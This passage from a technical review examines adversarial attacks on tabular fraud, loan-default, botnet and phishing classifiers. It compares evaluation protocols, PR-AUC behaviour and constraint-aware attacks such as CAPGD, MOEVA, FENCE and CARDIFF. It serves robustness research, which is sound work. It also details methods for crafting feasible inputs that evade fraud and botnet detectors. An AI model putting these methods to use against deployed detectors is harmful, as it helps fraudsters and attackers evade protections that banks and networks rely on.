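The likely reason is that C1 repairs the instalment but not every other relation between features. For example, if an applicant's open and total accounts start out equal, an attack without a mask can raise the number of open accounts above the total. The mask prevents this by freezing the bureau's records.

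Protocol A probably flipped about as many predictions. It produced 3.7 feasible flips, and the study rounds their share of A's total to 0.001, so the total could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 7,400. Square Attack, a black-box random search, flipped 2,797.3 predictions of the same kind of network when run without constraints. If A's total was also near 2,800, the network was almost as easy to fool with instalments that follow the repayment formula, and the impossible instalments in A's output were a by-product of the search.

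On IEEE-CIS, by contrast, the mask did stop the attack almost entirely. C1 flipped about 198 predictions, of which 93.7 (47.4%) were feasible, while C2 flipped only 4.3. Zeng and colleagues' explanation is that the loan model relies on features a borrower can change, while the payment model relies on features a fraudster cannot change.

That explanation depends on the mask, which they describe as conservative. A fraudster who cannot edit an internal risk feature directly may still shift it by behaving differently. Pierazzi and colleagues found similar side-effect features in apps. A looser mask could produce many more than 4.3 flips.

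C1's counts also include attacks that nobody could carry out. C1 lets the attack change every feature, including the bureau's records, yet 77.6% of its loan records pass the checker. The checker evidently does not test whether immutable features have changed, so some of the 2,071.0 flips counted as feasible describe valid loans that this applicant could not have applied for.

Only comparing B with C1 isolates the effect of projection, because C2 also changes the attacker's capability. The benchmark has no protocol with a mask but no projection. Such a protocol would have shown how many of the infeasible outputs on Lending Club came from the instalment and how many from features the borrower cannot change.

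### PR-AUC can mislead in either direction

C2 is the most realistic protocol and all its outputs are feasible, so its PR-AUC is the natural baseline for the others. On Lending Club, A and C2 both give 0.105, while B gives 0.306, which makes the model look almost unharmed. Ignoring the constraints, as A does, is therefore better on this dataset than filtering, as B does.

On Sparkov the opposite is true. The score of 0.005 under A suggests that the model is worthless under attack, but under C2 the score falls from 0.626 to 0.501. A's score is 0.496 below C2's, while B's is 0.125 above it. The pattern is similar on IEEE-CIS, where the scores are 0.075 under A, 0.412 under C2 and 0.433 under B.

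Evaluators have no standard correction for either shortcut. On these three datasets, the C2 score always lies within the range set by the A and B scores, but it can be at either end. C2 is also only one attack, and a better one could produce lower scores.

C1's PR-AUC is harder to interpret because it includes infeasible records. On IEEE-CIS it is 0.079, close to A's, but 54.7% of the records used to compute it still break a rule. The rise to 0.412 under C2 therefore reflects both the mask and the removal of the infeasible records.

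The exact agreement between A and C2 on Lending Club partly reflects a limit of the measure. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, prove that PR-AUC cannot fall to zero. If a share $\pi$ of the records is positive, meaning fraud or default, its lowest possible value is

$$1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}.$$

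This is the score of a model that ranks every positive case below every negative one. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 loans end in default. The worst possible ranking puts all 8,000 good loans ahead of the first default. Precision is then 1 in 8,001 at the first default, rises to 0.2 at the last, and averages about 0.107 across the 2,000 defaults.

The reported 0.105 is slightly below that minimum, but the minimum would be 0.105 if the default share were 19.6%, which rounds to the benchmark's 20%. The network therefore ranks practically every default as safer than every repaid loan under A, C1 and C2. PR-AUC can't fall any further, so it can't show whether C2 is a weaker attack than A. A smaller budget might reveal a difference.

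Boyd and colleagues recommend subtracting the minimum and rescaling, so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. The minimum here is 0.105, so the network's rescaled score is about 0.23 on the unaltered loans and about 0 under all three attacks. The rescaled score makes it clear that the attacks push the measure to about its minimum, which the raw score of 0.105 does not.

PR-AUC can also fall without any flipped predictions, as it did on the disguised card data, from 0.683 to 0.598. An attack can rank a fraud below many legitimate transactions without moving any transaction across the alarm threshold. The drop is uncertain, since the standard deviations over the three seeds are 0.189 before the attack and 0.262 after it.

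### What Protocol B actually scored

Zeng and colleagues write that Protocol B removes infeasible outputs, but its scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov suggest that it replaces them with the original records.

The Lending Club results support this. If B had removed every infeasible record, 100% of the remaining records would be feasible, but the table gives 99.8%. Restoring the originals would produce that figure if 0.2% of the original loans fail the checker, perhaps because the lender rounded their instalments. How many fail depends on the tolerance, which TabularBench, a robustness benchmark for tabular models, lets evaluators set for each equation.

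B's score on Lending Club also varies little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Only about 0.1% of A's outputs were feasible, so removing the infeasible ones would have left very few loans, and their PR-AUC would probably vary more. Restoring the originals would leave almost the whole test set unaltered, which would explain why the score of 0.306 is so close to the 0.308 for unaltered data.

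Square Attack's result on Sparkov also suggests that B did not drop infeasible records. 44% of the attack's outputs were feasible, and it cut the neural network's PR-AUC to 0.003, yet B's score was 0.625. If B had dropped the other 56% of the records, it would be quite a coincidence for the rest to score almost the same as the full unaltered set.

Restoring the originals is a reasonable way to score a system with a validity check, because it represents an attacker who submits the original record after the system rejects the altered one.

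### Which model looks most robust

CAPGD needs gradients, so it cannot directly attack XGBoost, which adds up the results of many decision trees. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared types of model using Square Attack, which needs only a model's scores. They ran it on the neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble of different types of model. The table gives PR-AUC, with the best model in each row in bold.

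| Dataset | Protocol | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | A | **0.109** | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| | B | 0.432 | **0.548** | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | A | 0.121 | **0.179** | 0.139 |
| | B | 0.305 | 0.360 | **0.367** |
| Sparkov | A | 0.003 | **0.109** | 0.074 |
| | B | 0.625 | **0.678** | 0.507 |
| Disguised card data | A and B | 0.651 | **0.774** | 0.728 |

On IEEE-CIS, filtering reverses the ranking of the three models, so a bank choosing a fraud model would pick the neural network under protocol A and XGBoost under protocol B. On Lending Club, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost by only 0.007. On Sparkov, XGBoost stays first and the other two models swap places.

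These reversals are real, but they are weaker evidence about robustness than they seem. On the three datasets with constraints, the neural network's score under B is within 0.003 of its score on unaltered data. If the same holds for the other models, the B ranking mostly reflects how well the models perform without an attack. A ranks them by how well they handle inputs that are largely impossible.

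Neither ranking shows the bank how the models compare against feasible attacks. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack under C1 or C2. Their table of defences includes C2 scores for the neural network and the ensemble, but none for XGBoost alone.

The ranking of the models also depends on the metric. On Lending Club under A, Square Attack flipped 2,797.3 predictions of the neural network, 2,836.3 of the ensemble and 290.3 of XGBoost. The ensemble is the worst of the three by this count but second by PR-AUC. A model that rarely predicts default has fewer default predictions for the attack to flip, even if the attack badly damages its ranking of the loans.

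A smaller check with HopSkipJump suggests that the choice of attack can matter more than the choice of protocol. On the anonymized card data, Square Attack left XGBoost with a PR-AUC of 0.774, while HopSkipJump reduced it to 0.002, a larger gap than any difference between protocols A and B. HopSkipJump normally searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction instead of keeping to a fixed budget, so it may have made larger changes than Square Attack did.

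The two attacks gave XGBoost similar scores, 0.179 and 0.185 on Lending Club and 0.037 and 0.060 on IEEE-CIS. The HopSkipJump figures come from one seed on Lending Club and two on IEEE-CIS. Because HopSkipJump takes a lot of computation, Zeng and colleagues ran it only on XGBoost and left it out of the ranking.

### CAPGD as an unconstrained attack

CAPGD is a strange choice for Protocol A, since Simonetto and colleagues designed it to respect constraints. Their published version penalises broken constraints in the loss and repairs the record at every step. The code has the same features. According to *Attacks*, the documentation for TabularBench's attack library, CAPGD takes a set of constraints as an input and by default repairs equations at every step and at the end.

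Protocol A cannot have used those defaults with Lending Club's constraints, because the attack would then have recalculated the instalment in every output, and 99.9% of A's outputs were infeasible. The algorithm in *FraudBench* also shows no constraint handling under A; the attack proposes a change, and the program enforces the budget. A therefore appears to be CAPGD without its constraint handling, which leaves an adaptive form of PGD.

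This makes A a fair unconstrained attack, but the label is misleading because it could lead readers to conclude that CAPGD as published finds only 3.7 feasible flips on Lending Club. Simonetto and colleagues found CAPGD highly effective on data from the same lender. It reduced one network's accuracy on defaults from 68.3% to 0.2%, even with infeasible outputs counted as failed attacks.

They also tested the attack without the repair at every step. On Lending Club, this raised robust accuracy by 4 to 24 percentage points, depending on the network, so the attack was weaker but still worked. On their other three datasets, it made almost no difference. The large gap in *FraudBench* thus comes from comparing some constraint handling with none. It does not measure how much repairing every step helps an attack that is already guided by a penalty.

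C1 also differs from the published CAPGD. As written, it adds projection to the stripped attack but does not penalize violations of other constraints, which may be why 22.4% of its loan records were infeasible. Zeng and colleagues leave a broader comparison with other constraint-aware attacks, such as MOEVA, to future work.

### The budget and the attacker's costs

The budget makes the categorical results hard to interpret. If a payment has the card type 0 / 1 / 0, an attack with a budget of 0.1 can at most change it to 0.1 / 0.9 / 0.1. The middle value is still the largest, so the projection restores 0 / 1 / 0. This happens at every step, so the attack can never switch to another card type. This assumes that the one-hot features keep their values of 0 and 1 after preprocessing, as the projection formula implies.

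C1 in effect makes every category immutable on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. Sparkov's PR-AUC rises from 0.005 under A to 0.440 under C1, which shows how much the unconstrained attack depended on meaningless mixtures of categories. The rise doesn't measure robustness to valid category changes, such as a thief buying groceries instead of electronics. An attack that could make these changes might do much more damage, so 0.440 and 0.501 probably overstate the model's robustness.

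It also blurs Zeng and colleagues' distinction between feasibility, which projection is meant to enforce, and attacker capability, which the mask is meant to enforce. With a budget this small, projecting a category prevents the attacker from changing it, even if the mask allows the change.

The instalment has the opposite problem, because the program overwrites it after enforcing the budget. Suppose one standard deviation is 9,000 for the loan amount and 260 for the instalment, so that the budget allows the amount to rise by 900 and the instalment by 26. On the terms used earlier, 36 months at 1% a month, raising the loan from 10,000 to 10,900 raises the instalment by 29.89, slightly more than the budget allows.

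Simonetto and colleagues guard against this overshoot with a final check that an output is misclassified, feasible and within the budget. The algorithm in *FraudBench* checks only misclassification and feasibility at the end, so the protocols don't have exactly the same budget. The overshoot is probably small, so it is unlikely to account for much of the gap between 3.7 and 2,071.0.

Even if the program enforced the budget perfectly, the budget would show little about how hard an attack is to carry out. An applicant who asks for 900 less only gets a smaller loan, and asking for 5,000 less may be nearly as easy, but only the first change fits the budget. *FraudBench* acknowledges this limitation and calls its budget a stress test, not an economic model of attacks.

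*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposes limiting attackers by cost, for instance with a financial budget, and considering how much each successful attack is worth to them. A card thief who lowers a purchase from 900 to 300 may avoid detection but gives up two thirds of the money. Counting only how many predictions flip gives that attack the same weight as one that gets the full 900 through.

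The algorithm in *FraudBench* takes any test record and counts a change of prediction in either direction as a success, so it can count a good loan that now looks like a default. No applicant would want that result, although a saboteur might. Simonetto and colleagues attack only correctly classified records from the class that an attacker wants to escape, such as bad loans and phishing addresses.

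Three seeds is also a small sample for such rare events. The averages of 17.0 and 13.0 feasible flips on Sparkov come from totals of 51 and 39, and the average of 4.3 on IEEE-CIS comes from a total of 13. The table includes no measure of spread for these counts, so the small difference on Sparkov could easily be noise.

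## Attacks that respect constraints while they search

The projection in *FraudBench* restores only the rules that a program can fix by overwriting a value, such as the instalment or the card type. A rule like "open accounts do not exceed total accounts" can be satisfied by many different values, and a strong attack should choose ones that help fool the classifier. To do this, many attacks measure how far an example violates each rule and try to reduce that amount while they search.

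### Turning rules into penalties

Simonetto and colleagues translate each rule in their constraint language into a penalty that is zero if the record satisfies the rule and grows as the record gets further from satisfying it.

| Rule | Penalty | Loan example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\, a-b)$ | 22 open accounts, 20 in total | 2 |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\, a-b+\tau)$, with $\tau$ tiny | Two values that must differ are equal | $\tau$ |
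| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b \rvert$ | Instalment of 292.14 instead of 365.36 | 73.22 |
| A or B | The smaller of the two penalties | Term of 40 months instead of 36 or 60 | min(4, 20) = 4 |
| A and B | The sum of the two penalties | The account and term errors together | 2 + 4 = 6 |

A loan with all three errors has a penalty of 79.22. Most of that comes from the instalment, but only because amounts of money are larger numbers than counts of months or accounts. The choice of units therefore affects which rule has the most weight in the attack.

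The penalty for "or" creates a barrier between the allowed values. An attack that takes small steps from a term of 36 months to one of 60 has to pass through 48, where the penalty peaks at 12. If the attack follows the penalty's slope downward, it will return to 36.

The attack then maximises the classifier's loss minus the penalties:

$$L(x) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x).$$

The result depends on the weight on the penalties. In the earlier two-feature example, the score is $2x_1 - x_2$, an input is feasible only if $x_1 = x_2$, and the label flips at a score of 0.8. An attack might start at $(0,0)$, take sign steps of 0.1, and multiply the penalty $\lvert x_1 - x_2 \rvert$ by a weight.

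| Weight | Path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ climbs to 1 while $x_2$ stays at −0.1 | Flips the label, never feasible |
| 2 | Zigzags up the diagonal, landing on it every third step | Reaches (0.8, 0.8) and succeeds |
| 3 | Alternates between (0, 0) and (0.1, −0.1) | Never flips the label |

Simonetto and colleagues give every constraint a weight of 1. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, adjust the weights during the attack instead, using a standard optimisation method called the augmented Lagrangian. In simplified form, for a single constraint $c(x) = 0$, the attack maximises

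$$\text{score}(x) - \lambda\, c(x) - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\, c(x)^2,$$

then adds $\rho\, c(x)$ to $\lambda$ and repeats. In the two-feature example, $c(x) = x_1 - x_2$. With $\rho = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, the best point is $(1, 0.9)$, which just misses the diagonal. The update raises $\lambda$ to 1, and the best point becomes $(1,1)$, which is feasible and flips the label.

Nishad and colleagues keep a separate $\lambda$ and $\rho$ for each constraint, so one that is hard to satisfy does not raise the weight on the others. They mainly look for a single perturbation that works on many records. Counting only feasible flips, they report success rates 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points above the strongest competing method.

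### C-PGD

C-PGD, short for constrained projected gradient descent, adds the penalties to ordinary PGD. Simonetto and colleagues give the update as

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(R\Big(x^k + \alpha \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\nabla L(x^k) - \sum_i \nabla\, \text{penalty}_i(x^k)\Big)\Big)\Big).$$

The sum includes only convex penalties, which have no barriers like the one at 48 months. The repair function $R$ handles the other rules by overwriting features. The projection $\Pi$ then enforces the perturbation budget, which can break a rule that $R$ has just restored.

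### FENCE

FENCE avoids penalties by never leaving the feasible set. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, sort features that depend on each other into families and choose a representative for each family. The attack works as follows:

1. Find the changeable feature with the largest gradient.
2. If no other feature depends on it, change it and enforce the budget.
3. If it belongs to a family, change the representative and recalculate the rest of the family.
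4. If the new record exceeds the budget, halve the change and try again.
5. Repeat until the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants or the iterations run out.

In the loan example, the amount and the instalment would form a family with the amount as its representative. FENCE has the same weakness as overwriting, because only the representative's gradient determines the direction of the change. In the two-feature example, FENCE would succeed with $x_1$ as the representative but move the wrong way with $x_2$.

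Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on botnet traffic from CTU-13, a public dataset recorded at a Czech university. The features summarise traffic on 17 network ports, with one family of features per port. The attacker can only add connections, which keeps the original malicious traffic working. If the attack adds packets, it also updates the number of bytes, the duration, and the minimum and maximum per connection.

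FENCE succeeded on 99% of the botnet records the network had classified correctly, at a Euclidean distance of 16. In one example, the attacker needed only 12 extra connections on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

The other test of FENCE used a company's private data on malicious web domains, and FENCE fooled the classifier on 98.3% of 412 domains. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a well-known unconstrained method, did about as well, but its outputs were infeasible. One was a domain contacted by one computer, with 233.56 connections in total but an average of 59.94 per computer. Adjusting the dependent features after that attack finished left only 2 successes out of 412.

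"Feasible" has a limited meaning here. Chernikova and Oprea correct the average to 233.56 but leave the number of connections fractional, and none of their supported rules requires whole numbers. In one of FENCE's examples, the domain's registration age rises from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. They acknowledge the difficulty and note that an evaluator can make this feature immutable.

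### MOEVA

MOEVA (MoEvA2 in its original paper) is a genetic search that needs only the classifier's score, so it also works on models without useful gradients, such as random forests. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, it applies to any tabular task without expert knowledge of the domain, although someone still has to write down the constraints.

The search starts with many copies of the original record, which is feasible. In each generation, it creates new candidates by combining features from two existing ones and randomly altering some values within their bounds, leaving immutable features unchanged. It then compares all the candidates on their score for the true class, their distance from the original record, and their total penalty.

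MOEVA compares candidates on default probability, distance and penalty separately, rather than adding the three together. Suppose candidate A has a default probability of 0.40, a distance of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.02, while candidate B has values of 0.60, 0.10 and 0. A is better at fooling the classifier, but B is feasible, so neither ranks above the other and both can survive. A third candidate with values of 0.65, 0.12 and 0.02 ranks below A because it is worse on the first two measures and equal on the third.

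The search can therefore pass through slightly infeasible candidates on its way to feasible ones. Starting from the original input also makes equations easier to satisfy. For example, if the search leaves the amount, rate, term and instalment unchanged, the candidate still satisfies the repayment formula. A sign step changes every feature with a nonzero gradient, so it usually breaks the formula immediately.

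### CAPGD and CAA

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), Simonetto and colleagues trace C-PGD's weakness to its fixed schedule of step sizes, its single starting point, and its failure to react to progress or check feasibility between steps. CAPGD changes all of these:

- It starts with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps have improved the objective, or if the best value has stalled.
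- It uses momentum, so each move is a weighted mix of the new step (75%) and the previous move (25%). This helps the attack keep going in a direction that has worked.
- It runs from the original record and again from a random point within the budget.
- It repairs equations at every step, by setting the feature on the left-hand side to the value of the right-hand side.

Removing the adaptive step sizes or either starting point weakened CAPGD on all three datasets where it worked. On Lending Club, for example, CAPGD cut TabNet's accuracy to 6.3%, but only to 33.1% when it started from random points alone.

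The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. Across all experiments, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records that the search attacks missed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 that the other attacks missed.

### The 2021 comparison

Simonetto and colleagues first compared PGD, PGD with the solver repair mentioned earlier, C-PGD and MOEVA on two neural networks, one trained on Lending Club and the other on CTU-13. For each network, all the attacks had the same constraints and budget. The table gives percentages of the attacked records. The last column counts only records for which the attack produced at least one output that was both feasible and misclassified.

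| Data | Attack | Feasible | Flipped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 |
| | PGD and solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| | MOEVA | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| CTU-13 | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| | PGD and solver | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | C-PGD | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| | MOEVA | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the botnet data, the solver made every record feasible but reversed every misclassification PGD had caused. An evaluator who used only C-PGD, or only PGD with or without the solver, would have reported a feasible success rate of zero for a network that MOEVA could fool on every record.

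C-PGD did slightly better on Lending Club, but flipping a record's classification conflicted with keeping the record feasible. Outputs were feasible for 61.68% of all records, but for only about 45% of the records that C-PGD flipped. On CTU-13, the penalties cut the share of flips from 100% to 17.57%, and still no output was feasible.

The Lending Club results also give a real case in which an unconstrained attack's success rate is not an upper bound on the success rate of feasible attacks. PGD flipped only 22.20% of the records, even with impossible loans counted, while MOEVA found feasible adversarial examples for 97.48%.

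Loose constraints are less of an obstacle. On phishing addresses, an unconstrained attack on a random forest flipped the prediction for 11.25% of the records and had a feasible success rate of 8.50%, so about three quarters of its flips passed the filter. MOEVA reached a feasible success rate of 31.89%. Filtering the unconstrained attack's outputs missed most of the vulnerability mainly because the attack was weak, not because its outputs were infeasible.

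### Stronger gradient attacks

The 2024 experiments cover four datasets: Lending Club, CTU-13, phishing addresses and WiDS, a set of intensive-care records with 30 linear constraints. For each dataset, Simonetto and colleagues trained five types of neural network designed for tabular data: TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, VIME and STG. The attacks could move each input a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5.

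The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with infeasible outputs counted as failed attacks. CAA normally runs MOEVA for 100 generations, and the last column shows the results with 1,000 generations.

| Data | Network | Unaltered | C-PGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | CAA, 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 10.5 |
| | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
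| | VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| | TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| CTU-13 | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| | RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 0.0 |
| | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

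On Lending Club, C-PGD had no measurable effect on any of the five networks, while CAPGD reduced RLN's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%. A bank that had tested RLN only with C-PGD would have concluded that feasible attacks were harmless. A weak constraint-aware attack can thus mislead an evaluator just as filtering can, and the mistake may be harder to notice because the attack did take the constraints into account.

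C-PGD may have failed partly because its step size shrank too quickly. The step size starts at a tenth of the budget and shrinks on a schedule that depends on the number of iterations. With the ten iterations used in 2024, the published formula divides the step size by ten after every step, so the ten step sizes add up to about 0.11 of the budget. With the 1,000 iterations used in 2021, each of the first 142 steps would be a tenth of the budget. The 2024 result is therefore poor evidence of how well C-PGD could perform with a better schedule.

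Whether CAPGD or MOEVA is the stronger attack depends on the network. On Lending Club, CAPGD reduced VIME's accuracy to 2.6% and MOEVA reduced it to 24.1%, but MOEVA was stronger on TabTransformer. CAA matched or beat both in all 20 combinations of data and network. In one of them, STG on Lending Club, a graph search called BF* was slightly stronger than CAA, reducing accuracy to 53.0% compared with CAA's 53.6%.

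### How long to search

All five botnet networks withstood CAPGD completely. RLN still looked robust after 100 generations of MOEVA, with 94.0% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 24.1% after 200 generations and to zero after 1,000. VIME's accuracy was already down to 40.8% after 100 generations and dropped to 0.2% with more.

The 2021 experiments also showed that a short search can make a model look more robust than it is. MOEVA's success rate on CTU-13 rose from 12.92% after 100 generations to 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. Simonetto and colleagues had extended the search because, in a trial run, the score for the true class was still falling slowly when the generations ran out. An evaluator can check whether that score is still falling at the end of a search before reporting that a model is robust.

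Running MOEVA for more generations can also make it less effective. On Lending Club, TabTransformer's robust accuracy under CAA rose from 7.9% with 100 generations to 10.5% with 1,000. If no candidate beats another on all three quantities, the algorithm still has to discard some, which can include a successful adversarial example. With a population ten times as large, the success rate no longer fell as the search went on. A simpler remedy would be to save every feasible adversarial example when it is found.

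Similar failures appeared with a larger budget. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the budget from 1 to 5, STG's robust accuracy on Lending Club rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise. The attack must have missed adversarial examples that it found with the smaller budget.

TabTransformer and STG kept almost all their accuracy on CTU-13 after 1,000 generations. They may be robust, or the search may still be too weak. STG learns to ignore some features. If it kept only features that the attacker cannot change, no attack could fool it, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

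### Why many constraints defeat gradient attacks

Simonetto and colleagues argue that, with the 360 relations in CTU-13, the penalties' gradients point in different and sometimes opposite directions, so the attack has no useful direction to follow.

The shape of the penalties makes this worse. The slope of $\max(0, a-b)$ is the same whether the record breaks the rule by a lot or a little. If a feature appears in ten broken rules that all push it the same way, their combined slope is ten times that of one rule and can outweigh the slope of the classifier's loss. A rule that still holds adds no slope, so its penalty doesn't steer the attack away from breaking it.

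All the rules must also hold at once. If each rule held independently with 99% probability, all 32 rules in a set would hold about 72% of the time, and all 324 rules in a larger one about 4% of the time.

Simonetto and colleagues tested the effect of the constraints by running CAPGD on CTU-13 while enforcing only some of them. The table gives robust accuracy for the three networks that MOEVA eventually broke.

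| Constraints in force | RLN | TabNet | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 limits on packet size | 75.3 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| 10% of the 324 ordering rules | 85.2 | 43.0 | 11.3 |
| 25% of the ordering rules | 93.4 | 59.9 | 37.8 |
| 50% of the ordering rules | 94.9 | 84.5 | 93.2 |
| All 324 ordering rules | 97.2 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| One equation with 90 features | 97.8 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| All 360 constraints | 97.8 | 96.1 | 95.1 |

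CAPGD gradually stops working as the number of ordering rules grows. An ordering rule requires, for example, that the minimum value for a port not exceed the maximum. Removing any one group of rules from the full set did not help the attack, because the remaining rules were enough to stop it.

The single equation, which requires two sums of packet counts to be equal, stopped CAPGD as completely as the full set of constraints did. CAPGD's repair works only on equations with a single feature on the left, so it apparently could not repair this one, and the penalty alone rarely makes two sums exactly equal. Rewriting the equation with one changeable packet count on the left might have made the repair possible, so the way a rule is written could affect the measured robustness.

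FENCE's success on CTU-13 suggests that the obstacle is the penalties rather than the gradients themselves. FENCE also follows gradients, but it updates all of a port's features together, so it doesn't have to trade off broken rules against the classifier's loss. The comparison is rough, because Chernikova and Oprea used a different network, a different distance scale and a smaller set of rules. FENCE also requires someone to program the dependencies for each domain, while C-PGD and CAPGD need only a list of constraints.

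### Tabular foundation models

Most of the networks above learn one task from one dataset. A tabular foundation model instead learns from many artificial tables, then makes predictions for a new task using labelled examples, called its context, that are supplied along with the record. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL.

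Djilani and colleagues took their data, constraints and comparison models from TabularBench, the benchmark that uses CAA to test tabular models. It includes the Lending Club, phishing, WiDS and CTU-13 data, and a malware dataset with 24,222 features. They had to leave out the malware data and CTU-13, the hardest dataset in the 2024 experiments, because the foundation models can handle only about 500 features. The attacker could see the model's parameters and its context but could change only the record to be classified.

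| Data | Model | Unaltered | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| | TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| Phishing | TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| | TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| WiDS | TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| | TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

The phishing results show that robustness scores can mislead a buyer even when the attack respects every constraint. Under CAPGD, TabICL looks far more robust than TabPFNv2, with 82.9% accuracy against 47.6%. Under CAA, it is less robust, with 20.2% against 25.2%. TabICL probably scores high under CAPGD because it is hard to attack with gradients. Even the CAA scores are not the lowest an attack can reach, because both models' accuracy on phishing more than halved when Djilani and colleagues raised the number of MOEVA generations from 50 to 200.

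The foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL are not always less robust than other models. On phishing, CAA reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 97.4% to 16.3%, lower than that of either foundation model. On Lending Club, however, STG kept 52.6% accuracy, far more than either foundation model.

Adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another, so evaluators can reuse them to check a direct attack with little extra computation. Feasibility depends on the record and not on the classifier, which means a feasible example stays feasible against a different model. Records made to fool RLN reduced TabICL's accuracy on phishing to 17.5%, lower than the 20.2% from attacking TabICL directly, so the direct attack had missed some feasible adversarial examples.

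The 2024 experiments contain a larger gap of this kind. A direct attack left a random forest with 22.3% accuracy on Lending Club, but examples made for a neural network reduced its accuracy to 5.3%. A forest's score changes in jumps, so many small changes to the input don't affect it and give the search little guidance.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses a simpler attack on TabPFN-2.5, a newer version, and on TabICL. The attack takes momentum and shrinking step sizes from CAPGD but leaves out the penalties and the repair. It is called "constrained PGD", although it enforces only the budget and each feature's range. It runs for 50 steps against a neural network trained to imitate the target model, then sends the resulting record to the target.

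According to the study, its results concern the model and do not show that an attacker could generate such traffic. Its control was random noise with the same budget. The attack beat the noise in most settings, which suggests that its success came from the direction of the changes and not just their size. The same control would also be useful for a constraint-aware attack if the evaluator repaired the noisy records too.

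### Refinement with a diffusion model

Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, replace the penalty in PGD with a separate step that moves the record back towards real data. This step uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy records into realistic ones by removing noise in stages. Their method, CARDIFF, alternates a few PGD steps with a few denoising steps, and after each denoising step it moves the record in the direction that most reduces the constraint violations.

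They tested it on Lending Club data from TabularBench and measured violation as the sum of the squared errors in six relations between features.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF fooled the classifier more often than PGD did and came much closer to satisfying the constraints. CAPGD lowered accuracy the most but had by far the largest violations, more than five times those of PGD, which ignores the constraints. Such large violations are odd for an attack that repairs equations at every step. Dogoulis and colleagues may have run it without the repair, or a few very large errors may dominate the average.

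The average violation does not show how many records are feasible. An average of 1.8 could mean that most records are valid and a few are badly wrong, or that every record is slightly wrong. A loan whose only error was an instalment off by 1.36 would have a squared error of about 1.8, and a strict constraint checker would reject it. Dogoulis and colleagues do not say whether their robust accuracy counts infeasible outputs as successful attacks, so the figures cannot be compared with the 2024 results.

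The method also needs differentiable constraints, so it cannot directly enforce whole numbers or one-hot categories. Overwriting the instalment once at the end might make many of CARDIFF's loans feasible, but the study does not report how many of them would still fool the classifier.

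## Repairing adversarial examples after the attack

An evaluator can change an attack's infeasible outputs until they satisfy the domain constraints, instead of discarding them. Overwriting one value is enough when a formula determines that value, as with the instalment. This does not work when thousands of rules overlap, as they often do when a program has learned them from data. Evaluators then give the finished record to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical rules. Research on this kind of repair has led to a dispute over whether domain constraints by themselves make models hard to attack.

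### Learning constraints from data

In 14 of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, researchers wrote the constraints by hand from domain knowledge. This takes expertise and time, so other groups have a program learn the constraints from a sample of real records. Nishad and colleagues propose such a procedure alongside their attack.

Sheatsley and colleagues use an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that some real record breaks, so the remaining rules have no exceptions in the data.

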